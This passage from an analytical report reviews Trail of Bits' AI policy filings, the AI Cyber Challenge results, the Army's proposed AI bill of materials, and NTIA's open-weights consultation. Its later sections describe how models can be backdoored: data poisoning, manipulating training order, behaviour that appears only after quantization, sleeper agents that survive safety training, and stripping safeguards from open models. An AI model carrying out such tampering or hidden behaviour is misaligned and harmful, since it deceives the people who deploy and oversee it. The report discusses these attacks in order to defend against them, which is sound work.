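The contest also showed how much the conventional parts and careful engineering still mattered. Fuzzing alone could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Buttercup stopped working after the third of seven phases, and Team Atlanta won largely because its system kept running. About 79% of Buttercup's repairs were correct. Theori, which relied more on language models, got 32% right and finished third because of the penalties for wrong answers. Theori's leader nevertheless told Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that its system would work without the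 non-AI parts.

Brown and Khlaaf were therefore right about the models of early 2023 and right to recommend combining AI with older tools, but wrong to treat the weakness as inherent to language models. The graph approach also developed differently from what they expected. Zhang and colleagues do not list a graph neural network like VulChecker's among the finalists' main techniques. Buttercup builds a map of each program's functions and data types, but has language models search it.

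Evidence on smart contracts, the subject of the 2023 test, was more mixed as late as March 2026. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close': BlockSec challenges EVMBench on AI auditing* (2026) reports that the security firm BlockSec repeated a test by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, adding incidents too recent to be in the training data. The AI agents were worse at exploiting real contracts than the original test suggested. Checking for memorization, as Brown and Khlaaf recommended, is still worthwhile, although their conclusion was too broad.

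### Phishing and faster attacks

On national security, Brown and Khlaaf argued that AI would reduce the skill an attacker needs. Their first example was phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. They wrote that a chatbot could tailor a message to the victim with much less research and without the spelling mistakes that often give a fraud away. Chatbots already wrote fluent English in 2023, so this was more an observation than a forecast. They did not estimate how many more people would fall for such messages. Good grammar also does not hide a suspicious sender or link, which mail filters can check.

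Brown and Khlaaf were more worried about attacks on software. When a developer announces a flaw and releases a fix, attackers can use the announcement against anyone who has not yet installed the fix. They expected advanced or specialized models to help unskilled attackers exploit such flaws before organizations could react, and they considered critical infrastructure especially exposed. This fits poorly with their answer on defense, because a model that can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack must be quite good at analyzing code, and defenders could use the same ability.

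Organizations often take a long time to install fixes, which makes faster attacks more dangerous. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an official of ARPA-H, the federal health research agency that funded the AI Cyber Challenge with DARPA, told reporters that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Channel Dive reports that operators of critical infrastructure often struggle to test fixes on their customized equipment. The contest systems submitted fixes in 45 minutes on average, but a fix protects nobody until someone installs it. These delays justify the filing's concern about critical infrastructure, but they are not evidence that unskilled attackers have used AI to exploit them.

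Brown and Khlaaf worried mainly about flaws that were already public, so they probably underestimated the danger. The contest systems also found previously unknown flaws, and an attacker could use the same kind of system to find such flaws in open-source software. Anyone can now download Buttercup and run it on a laptop, which takes far less skill than building it.

The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. The systems had the source code and ready-made programs for feeding it test input, and they only had to make the software crash or otherwise misbehave. Turning a crash into control of someone else's computer takes further work, which the contest did not measure. The contest is therefore better evidence that AI helps find flaws than that it helps exploit them.

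### Measurement, money and watermarks

Brown and Khlaaf asked the government for three things. The first was a systematic way to measure what AI systems can do in cybersecurity, because in 2023 researchers mostly experimented by hand. As in the NTIA filing, Brown and Khlaaf wanted evaluators to establish a model's capabilities before assessing its risks.

This was Trail of Bits' best recommendation. The UK government later founded an institute to test advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as one of the company's most notable partners. The AI Cyber Challenge was also a form of measurement. The organizers knew which flaws they had planted, so they could count how many the systems missed and compare the finals with the semifinals.

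Good measurement is still difficult. *Introducing EVMbench*, OpenAI's description of the smart contract test that BlockSec repeated, explains that a model is scored by whether it finds the same flaws as human auditors. If the model reports another flaw, the scoring cannot reliably tell whether it is real, so a model would get no credit for finding flaws the auditors missed.

Trail of Bits also asked for more research funding, and warned that adversaries could otherwise catch up with the United States. DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge the following month, probably too soon for the filing to have influenced it. The planned prize money eventually reached $29.5 million. Trail of Bits received the prize for second place, $2 million as a finalist, and the earlier award for entering. The public also benefited, because DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software.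 Cybersecurity Dive has since described the contest's tools as a far cheaper way to find flaws than Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The weakest of the three requests concerned watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output. The method Brown and Khlaaf cited makes a model slightly favor certain words, chosen by a secret rule, so that anyone who knows the rule can detect the excess. They hoped this would let investigators trace malicious code to a particular model and so deter attackers. But code allows fewer choices of wording than prose, which leaves less room for a pattern, and an attacker can rewrite the code or pass it through another model. Even an intact watermark identifies only the model, so investigators would need the provider's records to find the person, and these do not exist when someone runs a downloaded model privately.

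### The strategy that did not appear

OSTP appears never to have published the National AI Strategy. President Biden instead issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. It called for benchmarks for harmful AI capabilities, including in cybersecurity, and for a trial of AI tools that find flaws in government software. Both measures resemble what Trail of Bits had asked for, but there is no evidence that the filing prompted them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

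In April 2025 the NITRD National Coordination Office (2025), which coordinates federal computing research, asked the public on OSTP's behalf how to rewrite the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. The Biden administration had already updated this separate document before it requested comments on the strategy.

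## December 2023 to July 2024: the Army's AI parts list and the consultation on open model weights

In December 2023 Trail of Bits gave the US Army detailed advice on how suppliers should document the AI models they sell. Two months later NTIA asked the public whether the government should restrict models that anyone can download. There is no sign that Trail of Bits responded to NTIA.

### A parts list for AI models

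The Army wanted advice on an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) for Project Linchpin, its program for developing AI and putting it into intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare systems. According to Breaking Defense, officials believed private companies would develop algorithms better than the Army could. They feared an attacker might hide malicious code in a supplier's model, or "poison" the model by tampering with its training data.

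The idea came from the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program. Most software contains many components that other people wrote. When someone discovers a flaw in one, an organization can search its SBOMs to find which of its systems contain that component.

Suppose a contractor supplies a model that spots vehicles in drone footage. An SBOM would list the software libraries the contractor used, but a model that spots tumors might use the same libraries. The drone model's behavior depends largely on its training footage and how people labeled it. Trail of Bits explained that the Army therefore proposed a list with three parts: an SBOM, a description of the model (including its design, settings, training data and intended use), and a history of the data.

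### What Trail of Bits wanted on the list

Brown, Travers and Khlaaf, in *Trail of Bits’s Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, supported the idea but warned the Army not to treat AI systems as "specialized software components". Adelin Travers was a machine learning assurance engineer at the company. The three asked for a good deal more detail than the Army had proposed:

| Subject | What the list should record | In the drone example |
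|---|---|---|
| Data | Raw data sets, and how people collected, cleaned and sampled them | Which flights supplied the footage, and which frames the contractor discarded |
| Labels | How the labels were made, by hand or automatically | Whether analysts or another program marked the vehicles |
| Transformations | Each change to the data on its way to the model | Cropping, resizing and color correction |
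| Model | Type, algorithm, settings, and the measure of error that training tries to reduce | Whether a missed truck counts as a worse error than a false alarm |
| Safeguards and interfaces | Limits on the model's behavior, and its links to ordinary software | A rule that sends doubtful sightings to a person |
| Tools | Software for training, converting and running the model | The program that shrinks the model to fit on the drone |
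| Hardware and infrastructure | Sensors, processors, and the security settings of the data pipeline | The camera and the graphics chip |

The Army's proposal had left out specialized hardware such as graphics chips, which can have flaws of their own that leak data.

A list like this would help an assessor decide what to test. If all the footage came from desert flights, for example, the assessor would know to try the model over snow. The list would also help define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the contractor can claim the model works.

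The Army filing is somewhat at odds with Khlaaf's June comments to NTIA, in which she argued against a general AI license partly on the grounds that AI has no unique software components. In December, she and her colleagues wrote that AI and traditional software are "fundamentally different approaches to solving problems". Both statements can be true if "components" means only program code, but in the filing they treated data and settings as just as important to security, which weakens her earlier argument.

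### Automation and cost

Brown and colleagues thought compiling an AIBOM by hand was too expensive for anything but a trivial system. The work requires knowledge of many fields, and some of the information belongs to other companies, such as the firm that sold the data or trained the original model. They therefore wanted software to record each stage of development as it happens, from collecting the data to converting the finished model. Training involves chance, so nobody can reliably reconstruct these steps afterwards.

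Tools for the software part already existed, and Trail of Bits had written some of them. But it said that practical automatic tools for tracing the history of the data were "still years away". The Army would therefore have had trouble automating the part that makes an AIBOM more useful than an SBOM.

The Army also had nothing to check the list against. An SBOM is useful because software can compare each entry with CVE, a public catalog of known vulnerabilities. Brown and colleagues found no adequate equivalent for a model's settings or data processing. Existing AI databases mostly collected incidents and didn't strictly define a vulnerability. Brown and colleagues wanted a new database that software could read and that had such a definition.

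Cataloging bad training settings may be harder than they implied. A faulty version of a software library is usually faulty wherever it appears, but a training setting may be harmless in one model and damaging in another, so the catalog would have to describe when each setting causes trouble.

Brown and colleagues estimated that AIBOM tools would cost $2 million to $4 million to develop, that the database would cost a similar amount, and that each additional AIBOM would cost almost nothing once the tools were mature. For comparison, Breaking Defense reports that Linchpin's two contracts for AI-vetting tools in fall 2023 were worth at most $2 million combined. Trail of Bits builds this kind of software and could have competed for the work, so the Army had reason to get other estimates.

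### What the list cannot show

Brown and colleagues acknowledged that even a complete and accurate AIBOM would miss some attacks. A model learns from its data in small batches, and an attacker who controls their order can change what it learns without altering any images, so the list of data would look the same. An attacker can also plant behavior that appears only after quantization, a step that rounds the model's numbers so that it runs on smaller hardware. Someone with access to the running system could also replace those numbers during use.

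The list also does not cover models that another company runs. If the contractor's product sent footage to a model on OpenAI's servers, the Army would learn little about that model. And an AIBOM cannot prove that a particular output came from the model it describes.

Another danger is the "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in its input. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, this behavior survived safety training. An AIBOM could record that a model was trained on a billion web pages, but not which of them contained the trigger.

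Brown and colleagues therefore recommended other protections alongside the list. Digital signatures and checksums, which are short codes that change whenever a file changes, can reveal tampering. Some common file formats can run hidden code when a person opens a model, so they also recommended safe formats. Other tools scan the data for unusual patterns. These measures make it more likely that the Army receives the model it ordered, but someone still has to test whether that model can do its job, such as recognizing a truck in fog.

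### The Army settles for a summary card

The Army had abandoned the AIBOM by around mid-2024. Young Bang, the senior acquisition official behind the idea, had called it "critical" the previous August. He then told reporters that suppliers would instead provide a much less detailed "summary card", which he compared to a baseball card with "certain stats about the algorithm". Companies had objected that the full list would expose their intellectual property. Bang replied that the Army had wanted to understand security risks, not to copy anyone's designs.

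Brown and colleagues had predicted the high cost and the missing tools, but they did not mention intellectual property in their filing. Their advice would probably have increased the opposition, because they wanted suppliers to disclose more than the Army had asked for. One solution would have been for an independent assessor to read the full list in confidence and report only the problems to the Army. Brown and colleagues did not propose this in the Army filing, although it would have matched the company's advice to NTIA on independent assessment.

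Bang said the Army would retrain and check outside models in an environment it controls. That should help with models that perform badly on military data. It is a weaker defense against a sleeper agent, since Hubinger and colleagues found that further training may not remove the hidden behavior.

Suppliers can now write an AIBOM in a standard format. CycloneDX, one of the two main SBOM formats, added support for machine learning models in June 2023, before Trail of Bits replied to the Army. The other, SPDX, added support for AI models and data sets in April 2024. Suppliers can record the origin of their training data in either format, but neither can force them to.

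### NTIA's question about open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to consult the public about such models. NTIA ran the consultation and published its questions in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26.

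The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. NTIA asked how the risks of open and closed models compare, whether anyone can regain control of weights once released, and what role the government should play in restricting or supporting them.

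NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that followed in July, explains what changes when a developer releases weights. Users can adapt the model, including by removing its safeguards, as researchers had done to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer cannot see what users do or take the model back. Users can also run the model on their own computers, so hospitals do not have to send patient records to an AI company, but criminals get the same privacy.

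### Marginal risk

NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what closed models and other technology already pose. Some invented figures show the difference this makes. Suppose that a novice tries to break into a test network with different kinds of help:

| Help available to the novice | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Search engine and ordinary hacking tools | 5% |
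| Closed model, after getting around its safeguards | 12% |
| Best open model already released | 14% |
| New open model with its safeguards removed | 15% |

The novice succeeds 15% of the time with the new model, only 1 percentage point more than was already possible before its release. NTIA would count a risk as marginal only if the new model poses more of it than closed models, other technology, and open models already in circulation. This prevents the government from banning a model for something a search engine does equally well. NTIA quotes 17 commenters who discussed or endorsed the approach, including Meta, Microsoft and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

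The test can miss danger that builds up as models improve in small steps. If each new release adds 1 point to the one before, ten releases add 10 points, yet none looks dangerous by itself. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another, but its comparison with earlier open models can still hide this gradual increase.

Good evidence was also scarce. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton, whose comment Stanford HAI (2024) published, reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse. In six of the seven, they found no persuasive evidence of marginal risk, because the studies had not considered existing technology or how defenders would adapt. The exception was AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Most of the research therefore could not show whether the marginal risk was large or small.

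### Neither restriction nor a promise

The cybersecurity evidence was mixed. OpenAI told NTIA that it had stopped state-linked hackers from using its models, which it could not have done if they had been running their own copies. NTIA replied that these hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones were available. It thought phishing might be the most significant near-term risk from open weights, and it doubted that hackers would always bother to replace tools that worked. Open weights would also help defenders, who could examine sensitive data without sending it to another company.

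NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but said it could not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for concern, and act if the risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits. Possible responses included limits on access to models, better phishing filters, and controls on the materials for making weapons.

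Waiting for evidence is risky because nobody can reverse a release, and NTIA admitted that proof of danger might emerge only after a model was public. Its best answer was to watch closed models for early warning, because open models tend to reach similar abilities later. Commenters' estimates of the delay ranged from about six months to a year and a half, which is little time for a government to test a model, agree on a threshold and pass a rule.

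In an appendix, NTIA shows how thresholds might work. For a weapon that a model helps someone build, officials would grade how much expertise the builder still needs and how hard the materials are to buy, then look up possible responses in a grid. This resembles the hazard index in Khlaaf's March 2023 paper. But the grid was only an illustration, so NTIA had still not set an acceptable level of risk, which Trail of Bits had asked governments to define in 2023.

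### Whose comments mattered

NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) examined how the agency handled them. She found 326 after removing duplicates, including 241 from individuals, 30 from companies and 25 from think tanks or research groups. About a third of the individuals were anonymous. She argues that NTIA did little to reach people without a direct stake in the subject, and that its report gave no details of the public response. NTIA staff agreed to discuss the process with her but then canceled.

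Her criticism of the report is overstated, because its endnotes quote dozens of commenters, sometimes at length, and note where they disagreed. She has a stronger case that NTIA did not show how the comments shaped its advice. The report does not summarize who supported what, so most of the individuals who commented could not tell whether they had made any difference.

The idea of marginal risk probably reached NTIA through a few researchers. Kapoor and colleagues, several of whom also contributed to the Stanford and Princeton comment, published a framework for measuring marginal risk the day after NTIA's request appeared. On March 21, six days before comments closed, the head of NTIA said in a speech that the agency had already learned the importance of marginal risk. NTIA's report then cited the framework repeatedly. A method that officials could apply seems to have influenced NTIA more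 than the number of people on each side did.

### No known filing from Trail of Bits

Trail of Bits appears not to have contributed to the consultation on open model weights. None of the policy comments it lists online concerns open weights or dates from 2024. The company is not among the commenters NTIA quotes on marginal risk, nor does it appear in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a selection of about 30 comments from companies and nonprofits. It may have submitted an unlisted or anonymous comment, but there is no basis for attributing a position on open weights to it.

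Trail of Bits' *How CISA can improve OSS security* (2023) advised five federal bodies on the security of open-source software, including programming languages that prevent memory errors. The filing is about ordinary programs, whose source code people can read, and not about open model weights, though the two subjects sound similar.

Some of Trail of Bits' other advice supports conflicting inferences about open weights. Its demand for independent assessment favors openness, since NTIA found that open weights make it easier for outsiders to examine a model. In its summary of the Army filing, Trail of Bits also urged companies that sell access to models to adopt "transparent, open-source principles", which favors openness too. However, a developer could satisfy both recommendations by giving assessors private access and publishing documentation, without releasing the weights publicly.

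The advice to the White House, by contrast, supports the case against open weights. Brown and Khlaaf worried about unskilled attackers, and a company cannot cut off an attacker who has a private copy of its model. The watermarks they recommended would also be hard to enforce, because anyone running the model privately controls how it chooses each word and can leave the watermark out.

### Open models since the report

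After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, his administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which encouraged open-weight models and left the decision to release them to developers. The plan called for NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt these models and for federal testing of advanced models for national security risks. It therefore kept some of the monitoring that NTIA had recommended while committing the government more firmly to open weights.

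American restrictions on model weights would have limited reach. NTIA had warned that their effectiveness would depend heavily on other countries' cooperation, and some of the most capable open models now come from China.

Developers can also take precautions before they release weights. Removing dangerous material from the training data is a stronger precaution than teaching a model to refuse, because users can easily undo the refusal training. But users can also train the model on the missing material later. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described such a case to NTIA. Less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model for biology, someone had trained it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans.

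Outsiders with enough computing power can test an open-weight model for dangerous abilities, but they cannot tell from the weights what the developer removed from the training data or how much it missed. An AIBOM of the kind Trail of Bits described to the Army would record how the developer filtered the data.
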